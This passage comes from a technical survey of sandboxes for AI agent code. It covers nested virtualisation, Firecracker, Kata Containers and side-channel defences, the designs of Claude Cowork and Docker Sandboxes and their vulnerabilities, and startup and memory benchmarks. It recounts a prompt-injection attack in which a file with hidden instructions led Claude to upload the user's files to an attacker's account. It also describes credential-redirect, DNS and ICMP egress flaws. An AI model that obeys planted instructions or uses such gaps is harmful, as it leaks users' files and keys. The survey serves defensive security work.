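KVM needs the processor's virtualisation features, which cloud providers often hide from the virtual machines they rent out. Where these features are hidden, customers have to rent bare-metal machines, which are whole physical servers with no hypervisor. AWS ran Lambda's microVMs on its own bare-metal servers, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the AI company DeepSeek's sandbox platform, also tested the platform's microVMs on bare metal. Customers can avoid this expense if their provider supports nested virtualisation, in which a rented virtual machine runs other virtual machines.

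AWS long refused to offer nested virtualisation. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) reports that AWS began offering it early this year on three families of machines. AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists about twenty families, all with Intel processors, at no extra charge. Google Cloud has offered the feature for years, but not on its cheap E2 machines or those with AMD or Arm processors. Microsoft's Azure also had it before AWS, and InfoQ quotes a developer who was running KVM inside an Azure machine in 2018.

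Google Cloud warns of a slowdown of 10% or more for programs that mainly calculate, and possibly a larger one for programs that mainly use the disk or network. The processor supports only one level of guest, so an exit from the inner machine goes first to the provider's hypervisor, which passes it to KVM in the rented machine. KVM's response can then cause further exits. Disk and network requests cause many exits, so package installation probably slows more than a long calculation.

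AWS gives no figure for the slowdown, but it advises customers to consider bare metal if their work is sensitive to delay. It also makes customers responsible for securing the hypervisor they run inside a rented machine, so they have to patch KVM themselves.

### Kernels, networks and missing devices

A container image holds only programs and files, but a microVM also needs a guest kernel, so an operator has to patch Linux on both the host and the guest. Each snapshot contains a running copy of the old kernel, so the operator must also rebuild snapshots after a patch. Lambda limits each microVM to 12 hours, so none can run an old kernel for longer than that. AWS updates its hosts by replacing the entire system image, because it found that updating individual packages left servers with slightly different software.

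Each microVM also needs a virtual network card, an address and firewall rules on the host. Clones of one snapshot all start with the same address, so operators commonly put each in a separate network namespace and translate its address on outgoing traffic. This setup also improves security because the egress allowlist is on the host, where code with administrator rights inside the guest cannot change it.

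Small mistakes in this configuration can be hard to find. When AWS moved Lambda to Firecracker, some customers reported slow domain name lookups. AWS moved them back to the old system while it investigated, and found that the guests were not caching lookup results. Few other problems appeared in a move that involved programs from hundreds of thousands of customers. Agache and colleagues say they found no software that failed in a microVM, except programs that need particular hardware.

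The most important hardware Firecracker lacks for AI work is the GPU, so an agent that trains a small model or tests GPU code needs a different sandbox. Firecracker also cannot share a folder with the host. An operator has to copy the project files in, or build them into a disk image, and copy the results out. This is reasonable in a cloud service but awkward on a laptop, where a developer may want to edit the files while the agent works.

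### Kata Containers and Kubernetes

Firecracker replaces only the monitor, so an operator still needs software to fetch container images, start machines and connect them. Kata Containers, an open-source project, supplies this for Kubernetes. If a pod's configuration selects Kata as the runtime in its `runtimeClassName` field, the host boots a virtual machine for the pod. A small program inside the guest, the Kata agent, receives instructions from the host and starts the pod's containers using the guest kernel's namespaces and cgroups. Kubernetes handles the pod like any other, and developers can use their existing container images.

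Containers in one pod share a guest kernel, so separate tenants need separate pods, as with gVisor. Kata can use several monitors, including QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, and the choice determines much of what the pod can do. QEMU can give a guest direct access to a GPU, but it is a much larger monitor. With QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, Kata normally shares the container's files from a host folder. Firecracker can't share host folders, so the operator must set up storage that presents each image as a disk. Some pods, such as those that use the host's network directly, need changes under any monitor.

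Kata needs KVM, so on rented machines it depends on nested virtualisation. Google Cloud's *Use nested VMs with GKE clusters* explains how to enable that for the machines in a Kubernetes cluster. In November 2026, AWS introduced an alternative called Nitro Sandboxes, which runs each chosen pod in a Firecracker microVM. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that customers turn it on with the same Kubernetes field and pay no extra charge. Nitro Sandboxes doesn't support GPUs and allows at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, so a machine with 96 virtual processors can hold up to 480. A Lambda server may hold thousands of microVMs.

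Other platforms also use virtual machines. *Tide* (2026) names Amazon's AgentCore and the sandbox company E2B among those that give each agent a microVM. InfoQ (2026) lists Azure's sandboxes for agent code as virtual machines that run on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor.

### Tenants on the same core

Page tables stop a guest from reading its neighbour's memory, but the guest can still time the hardware they share. Sharing is closest within a processor core, where simultaneous multithreading (SMT) runs two threads at once on the same caches and execution units. If the threads belong to different tenants, one can learn about the other from the small delays caused by competing for these resources.

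Firecracker's developers recommend turning SMT off on hosts with several tenants, and AWS does so for Lambda. This halves the number of threads a server can run at once, but it reduces useful work by less than half because two threads sharing a core slow each other down. On its older Lambda servers, AWS left SMT on and fixed each virtual machine to particular cores, which works for a few large machines but poorly for thousands of small ones. Linux can also schedule threads so that only those from the same tenant share a core, but part of a core is then idle whenever a tenant has only one thread to run. InfoQ reports that Nitro Sandboxes provide half the computing power on machines with SMT, possibly because of the same precaution.

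The developers also recommend that operators avoid merging identical memory pages or sharing files between guests, although this means using more memory. They advise enabling the host kernel's defences against Spectre and related attacks, which take some processor time. Agache and colleagues accept that operators in less demanding settings may skip some of these measures. A company that trains its own model on its own servers could reasonably keep SMT on, since a leak between two of its test runs would seldom matter, but a service that runs code for strangers should turn it off.

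These defences need regular updates. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a Spectre attack that lets a guest read its monitor's memory. The affected AMD and Intel processors did not fully separate branch predictions learned in a guest from those used by ordinary host programs. A guest could train the predictor, cause an exit, and make the monitor, QEMU, briefly run code that left traces of a secret in the cache. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read 32 bytes a second, fast enough to steal an encryption key. Turning SMT off would not have stopped it, because the guest and the monitor take turns on the same thread.

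Linux now clears the branch predictor after an exit, before the monitor runs again. The slowdown is about 1% in ordinary use and larger for guests that use the monitor often. Firecracker is an ordinary host program, so its operators need the patch too. They probably risked leaking less than QEMU's users did, because each Firecracker process serves one guest and an operator can keep most secrets out of it.

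## Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes: virtual machines on the user's computer

An agent on a user's computer is of little use without the user's files, but Firecracker cannot share a folder with the host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine and shares a folder that the user selects. Docker Sandboxes, which Docker released in January 2026 for coding agents, can do the same. Both products also give the code some network access and let it use some of the user's accounts. Nearly all their known failures involve the shared folder, the network access or the accounts.

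### Why Cowork has a virtual machine

Claude Code's approval prompts rely on users being able to read shell commands, which Cowork's users often cannot do. Anthropic gives the example of a `find` command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. A developer might notice that it was about to run in the wrong folder, but an office worker would have to guess. Since even developers approved about 93% of Claude Code's prompts, Anthropic wanted a boundary for Cowork that is always on and does not depend on the user's judgement.

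Cowork runs a Linux guest on the hypervisor supplied with the operating system, which is Apple's Virtualization framework on a Mac and the Host Compute Service on Windows. In the original design, the only host files the guest could access were those in the selected folder and a configuration folder named `.claude`. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the guest receives a session token with reduced permissions. Revoking this token does not affect the user's login.

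A hostile or mistaken agent can still damage the selected folder. If the user adds connectors, which link Cowork to other services, the agent may be able to do harm in those services too.

### Moving the agent out of the machine

An agent loop is the program that sends the conversation to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. In Cowork's first design, the loop ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork, unlike Claude Code, had no process outside the sandbox that could let a command run unprotected.

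With this design, Cowork stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the guest.

Anthropic separately moved the agent's local MCP tool servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. The servers had been hard to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they relied on. Some could not run inside it because they had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database.

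| | First design | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | Host |
| Local MCP servers | Virtual machine, where possible | Host |
| Code the agent runs | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |
| If the machine fails to start | Cowork is unusable | Claude can still reply and help with the fault |

Anthropic says that moving the loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and servers the agent's code can reach. That is true of the code, but the loop still handles the same untrusted documents, and any bug in it would now be in a host program.

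The local MCP servers seem the greater risk. They run with the permissions of ordinary installed software, and a prompt injection can lead the model to use them. Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which to allow. Users with no local servers keep most of the original protection, but installing one that can edit any file on the computer removes much of it.

Some of Cowork's other tools also bypass the guest's restrictions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that the network rules do not apply to web search and page fetching, an exception that Anthropic documents but users can easily miss. Cowork can also browse in the user's own copy of Chrome, where the user may be logged in to many accounts.

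### Shared folders

Cowork can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. The last mode guards against accidental deletion, a common problem, but an agent can presumably still overwrite a file's contents. Companies can also limit which folders their employees may share.

Before opening a file, the host has to check that the file is inside the shared folder. Anthropic warns that the host must follow any symbolic links before this check. Otherwise, a link inside the folder can pass the check and lead to a file elsewhere on the computer.

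Docker Sandboxes had a flaw of this kind on Macs. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, a list of published vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.4 out of 10. The host program that served shared files followed symbolic links when it reopened certain files, so code in the guest could read or change files outside the workspace. Another flaw left a read-only folder writable through another path, because Docker enforced the read-only setting inside the guest but not on the host.

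stack.watch lists 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes between June and mid-November 2026. None was in the processor's virtualisation features or in the way the hypervisor separates memory. At least five, however, could give code in a sandbox access to host files or programs that the user had not intended. Some needed the user to take a further step, such as copying a file out of the sandbox. The record supports Firecracker's decision to leave out shared folders, although a desktop product can hardly do the same. A count like this also depends on how closely researchers examine a product and how openly its maker reports flaws.

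A shared folder can be dangerous even when the sharing works correctly. Docker gives the agent write access to the project by default, and some project files contain commands that run later on the host. For example, git runs hooks when a developer commits a change, and a code editor may run tasks when someone opens the project. Docker's *Isolation layers* advises developers to review an agent's changes as they would a stranger's contribution, and to check git hooks separately because they do not appear in the usual list of changes.

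Docker's clone mode avoids this problem. The guest has read-only access to the project and works on its own copy, and the developer later fetches the changes and decides which to accept. The agent can still read all the original files, including any passwords stored in the project folder.

Clone mode also had a flaw. Docker ran some git commands on the host using the project's own git settings, as Claude Code once did. An earlier session with write access could have changed those settings to make git start a program. According to stack.watch, version 0.50.0 fixed the flaw.

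### Endpoint security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch running programs and opened files for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor what Claude was doing. The virtual machine prevented it, because EDR software detects the whole machine as a single hypervisor process and cannot inspect the programs inside.

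Claude Code's sandboxed commands are ordinary host processes, so this problem arises only with the virtual machine's stronger boundary. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A log may show how an attack happened, but the files may already be gone. A company that must monitor every program on its computers may therefore have to forbid Cowork or accept less visibility.

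### Files that left through an approved address

Cowork's network rules allow the guest to contact only approved domains, including that of Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access Claude. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the AI security company PromptArmor, describes how an attacker could use that approval to steal documents. PromptArmor published its findings two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, and Willison (2026) linked to them the same day in *14th January 2026*.

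The attack began with a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to Anthropic's file storage. The virtual machine worked as intended, but Cowork's proxy let the request through because it checked where the request was going and not whose account it would use. The files therefore ended up in the attacker's account.

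According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor said that the same weakness came to light in Claude Code in October 2025 and that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files, but this advice is hard to follow because the product is meant to work on users' documents.

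Anthropic then added a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and accepts only those with the session's own token. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

The proxy's position means that code that gained administrator rights in the guest might be able to interfere with it. Anthropic says that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine are enforced outside the guest kernel and would survive such an attack.

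### Everything an approved domain can do

An entry on an egress allowlist names a destination, but that destination may offer many functions. Suppose an agent needs to download a library from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. GitHub also accepts uploads, including to projects an attacker owns, so a rule that allows the domain for downloads also allows uploads. Anthropic now treats each entry as granting access to every function at that destination.

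To allow only downloads, a proxy must check the account and the operation in each request. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it first. Claude Code's proxy does not do this by default. Someone must also write rules for each service and update them when the service changes. It is often simpler to give the agent a tool that performs one task, as Cloudflare does when it passes an object into an isolate.

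Broad allowlist entries make the problem worse. Docker warns that its default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides AI, and suggests that users remove entries they do not need.

Docker Sandboxes had a flaw in October that resembled the Cowork incident. In both cases, the proxy approved a request's destination without checking which account would receive the data. Docker's proxy adds the user's credential to requests for certain services, but it did not always remove a different credential that the sandboxed code had supplied. Some services could then treat the request as coming from an attacker's account.

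### Two gaps in Docker's network rules

Docker gives each agent administrator rights inside its own microVM and relies on the hypervisor to contain it. The microVM has its own copy of Docker, so the agent can build and run containers without controlling the Docker software on the host. Outgoing connections pass through a proxy on the host, so code in the microVM cannot change the proxy's rules.

In June 2026 Docker disclosed two cases in which traffic escaped those rules. The first involved DNS lookups, which programs usually make before contacting a website to turn its name into a numerical address. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), Docker applied its allowlist to web connections but not to these lookups. The name in a lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so code in the sandbox could use lookups to send data to a domain that was not on the list.

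The second flaw involved ICMP, the protocol that the `ping` command uses to test a connection. Docker blocked ICMP when it first created a sandbox's network. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes how Docker did not reapply the block when its background program restarted and rebuilt the network from saved data. A developer who tested only a new sandbox would have missed the problem.

OSV rates each flaw 5.7 out of 10 and lists version 0.33.0 as the fix for both. Docker's internal DNS server now follows the network policy. A stronger hypervisor would not have helped in either case, because the traffic left through connections that Docker provided.

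### Credentials outside the guest

A coding agent often needs a key for its model provider and another for GitHub. With a credential proxy, the developer stores the real keys on the host and the agent gets only placeholders. When the agent sends a request to the provider, the proxy on the host puts the real key into the request's header. Code that searches the virtual machine's files and memory therefore can't find the real keys.

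The code can still use the key while the sandbox is running. If the proxy adds a GitHub token that can write to 50 projects, a prompt injection may be able to damage all 50. A service might also repeat a key in its reply. For keys that developers set up themselves, Docker's proxy masks any copies it finds in replies, but Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that this cannot catch every form a key might take. Docker also forwards requests to the host's SSH agent by default, so code in the guest can use the user's SSH keys to log in to servers or sign data, although it cannot copy them.

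This design depends on the proxy sending each key to the right place. In Docker Sandboxes, a kit can help determine where a key goes. A kit is a packaged agent configuration that may come from a third party. From version 0.43.0, Docker asked the developer to approve the domains that could receive a key and saved the approved list, but the proxy did not check the destination against this list. It checked only that the developer had approved the service at some point, then sent the key to whichever domains the current version of the kit named. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's summary, which confirms that the product did not enforce the approved destinations.

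The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes a flaw found by Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs. An update to an approved kit could redirect a developer's real API key without prompting the user again. The log would show an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a dummy key and a test server. Thirteen built-in integrations use the same mechanism, though Kennedy tested only one. No one has reported an attack.

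Kennedy rates the flaw's severity at 6.9 and Docker rates it at 5.6 on the same scale, partly because only Kennedy counts harm to the account that the key opens. Kennedy's approach seems more useful to developers, since that account is what they stand to lose.

Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0. According to PCQuest, this version enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and OAuth, a common sign-in system. Because the old log did not record where keys were sent, anyone who used third-party kits with an affected version would be wise to replace the keys involved.

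### SideKernel on a Mac

SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox for Macs, is meant to make a microVM convenient enough for everyday use. When a developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, it starts a new virtual machine with that folder already shared. It currently supports only Claude Code.

The virtual machine monitor uses Apple's Virtualization framework and starts a small Linux kernel from Kata Containers. A program inside the guest mounts the shared folder and communicates with the host through a virtual socket, a direct channel that does not use the network. A credential proxy on the host adds Claude's login to outgoing requests. The agent can request a copy of a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the user must approve the request on the host.

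Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. The agent can change or delete anything in the shared folder. When a program in the guest starts a server, SideKernel automatically makes it reachable from the Mac, so a hostile agent could present a malicious service there. A switch can block all outside traffic except connections to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs to keep working. The Cowork incident involved that same API, so the switch would not by itself prevent the same kind of theft.

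Prasakis based these choices on the informal survey of coding-agent users. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about networking, eight about having to set everything up again and seven about sharing files. Prasakis then wrote 23 tests of features that address these complaints:

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total passed |
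|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Although the totals are equal, Docker Sandboxes has two security features that SideKernel lacks. It lets users approve individual domains and see which ones the agent has contacted. SideKernel lost points for lacking these features but gained points for others, such as pasting images into a session.

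The tests check whether each feature exists and weight all features equally. They do not measure speed, memory use or resistance to attack. Prasakis designed the tests, did the scoring and built one of the products, and acknowledges the possible bias.

The survey only partly supports the idea that inconvenience is the main obstacle. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, and four had looked into one and found it too difficult. An easier product may keep existing users from giving up, but it will not attract people who see no need for a sandbox.

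SideKernel has had no formal security review. Prasakis argues that its design makes it safe, because an attacker would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor to reach the host. Docker's record suggests that the shared folder, the credential proxy and the network switch need at least as much scrutiny as the monitor. Prasakis leaves open how SideKernel compares with Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox that Claude Code uses. Seatbelt has a clear advantage for developers of Mac software, because SideKernel's guest runs Linux and can't be used to test native Mac applications.

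## Side-by-side measurements of startup, memory and kernel use

AWS timed Firecracker on a 48-core server, while Wang and Zheng timed Docker on a six-core workstation, so nobody can tell from their figures which starts faster. A fair comparison needs the same machine and workload. Researchers have published several such comparisons, although most of them built one of the systems they tested.

### Cold starts on one server

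Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026), in *Nanvix*, timed sandboxes on a physical Intel server with 20 cores and 32 GiB of memory. Each sandbox ran a small web server that sends back whatever it receives. Timing began when a client sent a 32-byte request, with no sandbox running, and ended when the client received the reply, so it included creating the sandbox and its network device, loading the program and answering the request. The table gives the median of 1,000 runs and the 99th percentile, the time that only one run in a hundred exceeded.

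| Sandbox | Median (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 | 19 |
| Nanvix, tenant's shared machine already running | 7 | 11 |
| Hyperlight | 8 | 22 |
| Nanvix, nothing running | 28 | 41 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, restored from a snapshot | 41 | 118 |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 | 84 |
| gVisor | 161 | 1,186 |
| Unikraft | 321 | 348 |
| Cloud Hypervisor, full boot | 1,048 | 1,070 |
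| Firecracker, full boot | 1,055 | 1,098 |

Microsoft's Hyperlight starts a virtual machine without an operating system in 8 milliseconds, which is close to the minimum for any virtual machine. Firecracker therefore spends most of its one-second startup booting Linux and setting up the network, and starting from a snapshot avoids most of the boot. Small details of the setup also affect the results. In the Firecracker test, the script that created the network device called `sudo`, and that call alone added more than 10 milliseconds.

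Nanvix, the researchers' own system, avoids booting Linux for each program. Each program gets its own small virtual machine, whose kernel manages only memory, processes and threads. That kernel forwards file and network operations to a second virtual machine, which runs Linux and serves all of one tenant's programs. In 2025 records from Huawei's cloud, a tenant already had another request in progress about 80% of the time, so usually only the small machine would have to start.

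Nanvix's design has drawbacks for running AI-generated code. Programs from the same tenant share a Linux kernel, so they are about as well isolated from each other as containers. Developers must recompile their programs for Nanvix, and the prototype supports only 32-bit code on a single core. The prototype could run a short Python script with its own version of Python, but a coding agent could not install ordinary Linux packages in it.

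The team also replayed a minute of Huawei's traffic at increasing rates, with a cold start for every request. gVisor kept up with 8.6 requests a second, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor with 43, and Nanvix with 862. No system ran out of memory; they slowed down because new sandboxes competed for the host's resources. Snapshots did not raise the rate of 43 requests a second. Segarra and colleagues conclude that a provider using Nanvix would need 20 to 100 times fewer servers. That range is probably too precise, because the tested rates seem to have been far apart. The results correspond to a five-hundredth, a hundredth and a fifth of the full traffic, so a system listed at 43 might have managed considerably more. Real services also reuse sandboxes or keep a warm pool, so they don't need a cold start for every request.

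### Where Docker's half second goes

In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) started containers 50 times on each of three machines, with the images already downloaded. Two were Azure machines with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, identical except for their storage. The smallest container took 568 milliseconds to start on average with solid-state storage and 1,157 with a hard disk. On the third machine, a Mac, it took 1,528.

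Image size hardly affected startup time on solid-state storage. A 155 MB Python image started in 554 milliseconds, slightly faster than the smallest image. On the hard disk, larger images took up to 15% longer. A first run would also include the download time, which depends on image size.

Creating namespaces took only about 8 milliseconds, less than 1.5% of the total startup time. Khan attributes the other 560 milliseconds or so to Docker's own software and to storage, but did not time each step. A sandbox that uses the kernel's isolation features without Docker's image and container management can therefore start much faster.

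The test cannot isolate the delay that virtualisation adds, because the Azure machines are also virtual machines and the Mac has a different processor. Khan attributes the Mac's extra delay to virtualisation because Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine. The results do show what a developer might experience. Startup time on the Mac also varied far more from run to run, with a standard deviation of about half a second.

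### Why published startup times disagree

*Boot & restore latency*, a page of test results for one virtual machine project, reports three timings for the same small guest, any of which a company could truthfully advertise. The kernel booted in 204 milliseconds, a user could type commands after 1.24 seconds, and restoring a saved copy took 115 milliseconds.

Firecracker's 125-millisecond startup time covers the period up to the start of the guest's first process, before the user's program has loaded. Under Firecracker's specification, it also excludes the time taken to start the monitor. The 1,055 milliseconds that Segarra and colleagues measured includes time for the program, the network device and a reply. Much of the gap may be due to the choice of guest kernel, since Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to boot than AWS's in the 2020 tests.

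Startup times for Unikraft, which combines a program and a minimal kernel in one image, are also hard to compare. Its developers originally reported only its boot time, under a heavily modified version of QEMU. Segarra and colleagues used standard QEMU and measured the time until they received a reply, so their result of 321 milliseconds can't be used to check the original figure.

Restore times are also hard to compare. The 115-millisecond restore copied all 512 MiB of the guest's memory before the guest resumed, so a larger guest would take longer. Firecracker's 4-millisecond restart defers most of that loading. The 115-millisecond test also had its files in the host's page cache, and reading them from disk would have added time.

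A warm pool of sandboxes started in advance hides even more of the startup work, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* notes that Kubernetes's Agent Sandbox offers one. Loading libraries also adds to startup time, because a script that analyses a spreadsheet with pandas cannot begin until Python has loaded it. In tests on 15,000 scripts, *Readie* reduced both startup and total running time by restoring snapshots that already had libraries in memory.

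### The share of time lost to startup

Startup matters most when the program is short. If a sandbox takes time *s* to start and the program then runs for time *r*, startup takes up *s*/(*s* + *r*) of the total. Wang and Zheng list approximate startup times for several sandboxes, which give these shares:

| Sandbox | Startup | 50 ms command | 10 s test run | 15.5-minute session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
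| Sandlock | 6 ms | 11% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | 67% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 80% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| Docker | 300 ms | 86% | 2.9% | 0.03% |

Docker's 300-millisecond startup takes up 86% of the total time for the 50-millisecond command, but only about 0.03% for the session, which lasts more than 930 seconds. For startup to take up at most 5% of the total, a program must run for at least 19 times as long as its sandbox takes to start, or about a tenth of a second for Sandlock and 5.7 seconds for Docker.

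The Sandlock figure is the only one in this table that Wang and Zheng measured. They also timed Docker in its usual configuration, at roughly 260 milliseconds, but the 300-millisecond figure is for a version that runs without administrator rights.

Based on the medians from Segarra and colleagues, startup accounts for 76% of the total time for the 50-millisecond command in gVisor and 95% in Firecracker. Restoring Firecracker from a snapshot lowers its share to 58%, which puts it ahead of gVisor again. Anyone choosing between the two for short commands should therefore test each with the startup method they plan to use.

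The formula includes a new sandbox for every command and excludes the time the model takes to reply. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, puts that time at 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. If each 50-millisecond command follows one such reply, Docker's 300-millisecond startup makes up 9% to 35% of the wait. An operator could hide most of the startup delay by starting the sandbox while the model writes the code.

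### Memory for each sandbox

Segarra and colleagues also measured memory, by starting copies of the web server until they had used 1 GiB and recording how much free memory each copy took. A program in Nanvix used about a tenth as much as one in a freshly booted Linux microVM, and 30 to 50% less than one in a restored microVM. The saving over restored microVMs depended on programs sharing a second virtual machine; when each program had its own, Nanvix used about as much memory as the restored microVMs. However, the test favoured snapshots, because every copy ran the same program and could use the same snapshot.

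A web server that only echoes requests needs a steady amount of memory, but an agent's needs change quickly. *ParaCell* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found peaks of up to 15.4 times an agent's average use, lasting a second or two. The host can give a guest memory in pages of 4 KB or 2 MB. Large pages speed up the double address lookup in a virtual machine, but the host has to supply a whole page even if the guest needs only a small part of it. Wu and colleagues recorded memory use once a second while Claude Code worked on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks. Memory use was 23% higher on average with large pages than with small ones.

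In ParaCell, the guest kernel signals the host whenever it needs or frees memory, in batches of small pages. ParaCell's developers compared it with HyperAlloc, an earlier method of returning unused guest memory to the host. With ParaCell, the host supplied 0.4% more memory than the guest was using on SWE-bench and 0.2% more on SkillsBench, a set of tasks for agents. With HyperAlloc, the figures were 15.9% and 35.8%. These percentages presumably count the guest kernel's own memory as in use, so they do not measure how much more memory a guest needs than a container.

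Confidential containers start slowly and use a lot of memory compared with most other options. They run each Kubernetes pod in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the host kernel cannot read it. The processor also signs a report of the software that the virtual machine has booted, which a customer can check. This protects code from an untrustworthy operator. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source Confidential Containers project on servers with 64 GB of memory in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*. With the image already cached, an almost empty pod took an average of 8.85 seconds over five runs to become ready after the Kubernetes request. Each idle pod used about 2,075 MB, so a server could hold about 30.

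At that speed, startup takes over 99% of the total time for a 50-millisecond command, but less than 1% for a 15.5-minute session. For long sessions, memory use is the greater concern. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the guest kernel and supporting software, but the figure is close to 2,048 MB, so it may largely reflect a fixed allocation that an operator could reduce. The test included no ordinary virtual machine, so it cannot show how much of the startup time comes from encryption.

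The researchers' alternative, dstack-capsule, puts many pods in one encrypted virtual machine. It started a pod in 6.25 seconds and used about 2 MB for each additional idle pod, on top of 793 MB for the shared software. But the pods share a guest kernel, so it is a poor fit for hostile code from several customers.

### Agent tasks on physical and rented machines

ParaCell falls between application-layer and hardware-level isolation. Each container has a separate guest kernel that handles its system calls, but ParaCell doesn't use the processor's virtualisation features. Wu and colleagues chose this design to avoid the overhead of nested virtualisation, and compared it with virtual machines like those Kata Containers uses. They ran the tests directly on an AMD server with 125 GB of memory, and also in a virtual machine on that server with 32 virtual processors, to simulate a rented machine.

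In their test, a trivial system call took 96 nanoseconds in the virtual machine, 107 in ParaCell and 404 in an ordinary container. The virtual machine's call goes only to the guest kernel, while the container's enters the host kernel, where the researchers had switched on side-channel defences that slow system calls. Without them, the container's call would have taken less time.

For agent tasks, the team ran SkillsBench's prepared scripts instead of a live model, so that every sandbox did the same work. They measured how long the tools ran, then estimated the user's total wait by assuming tools account for 40% of it. On the physical server, ParaCell's estimated total was 3.7% longer than the virtual machine's, which implies that the tools took about 9% longer. On the simulated rented machine, ParaCell's estimated total was 24.8% shorter.

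Large (2 MB) pages removed nearly all of that second difference, leaving the nested virtual machine only 1% slower than ParaCell. An operator who has to use nested virtualisation may therefore recover most of the lost speed by changing a memory setting, although this wastes memory as described above. Programs that use the system in other ways can still run much more slowly. In the worst of the SQLite database tests, the nested virtual machine took nearly ten times as long as ParaCell, a far larger slowdown than the 10% or more that Google Cloud mentions for calculations.

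ParaCell was up to 3.6 times slower than the virtual machine at creating and ending processes, which could slow an agent that runs many short commands. Wu and colleagues did not time gVisor, so their study does not show whether gVisor is faster or slower than ParaCell.

### gVisor's overhead in 2019 and since

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compared gVisor with `runc`, Docker's usual runtime, on a server with 16 cores and 128 GB of memory. Starting and removing a container took 1.01 seconds with `runc` and 1.12 seconds with gVisor on its KVM platform. Docker's own work accounted for most of the time in both cases.

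Some operations inside the container were much slower. A simple system call that the Sentry handled alone took 2.2 times as long as under `runc`. Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long (518 microseconds instead of 2.4) because the Sentry had to send a request to the Gofer. With a file system inside the Sentry, it took 12 times as long. Importing Python libraries from outside the sandbox usually took two to four times as long, and large downloads ran at about a third of the normal speed.

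The factor of 216 illustrates gVisor's design but is a poor guide to gVisor today, because the study predates directfs and the overlay, which let the Sentry handle files with much less help from the Gofer, and systrap, which replaced the slower of the two platforms tested. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower in the healthcare deployment and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. These delays are negligible next to the time the model takes to reply, but a long software build probably opens far more files than those agents did.

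Ratios for system calls also depend on the machine used for comparison. Engineers at Ant, writing for gVisor in 2021, reported that intercepting a call took 800 nanoseconds, about 11 times as long as the 70 nanoseconds for an ordinary Linux call. Young and colleagues had measured 630 nanoseconds in the Sentry and 220 outside any container, a ratio of less than three. gVisor's times are similar in the two tests, so the ratios differ mainly because ordinary calls were much faster at Ant.

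Once the sandboxes were running, Segarra and colleagues measured a median network round trip of 387 microseconds with a 2025 version of gVisor, compared with 240 for Firecracker and 121 for an ordinary process.

### How much of the host kernel each sandbox uses

In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) counted the lines of host-kernel code that ran under each system, using a tool that records every line the kernel executes. They ran calculation, networking, memory and file-writing workloads for ten minutes each on a ten-core server with Linux 5.4.

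| System | Host-kernel lines executed | Share of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | 63,163 | 7.8% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.6% |
| Container | 90,595 | 11.2% |
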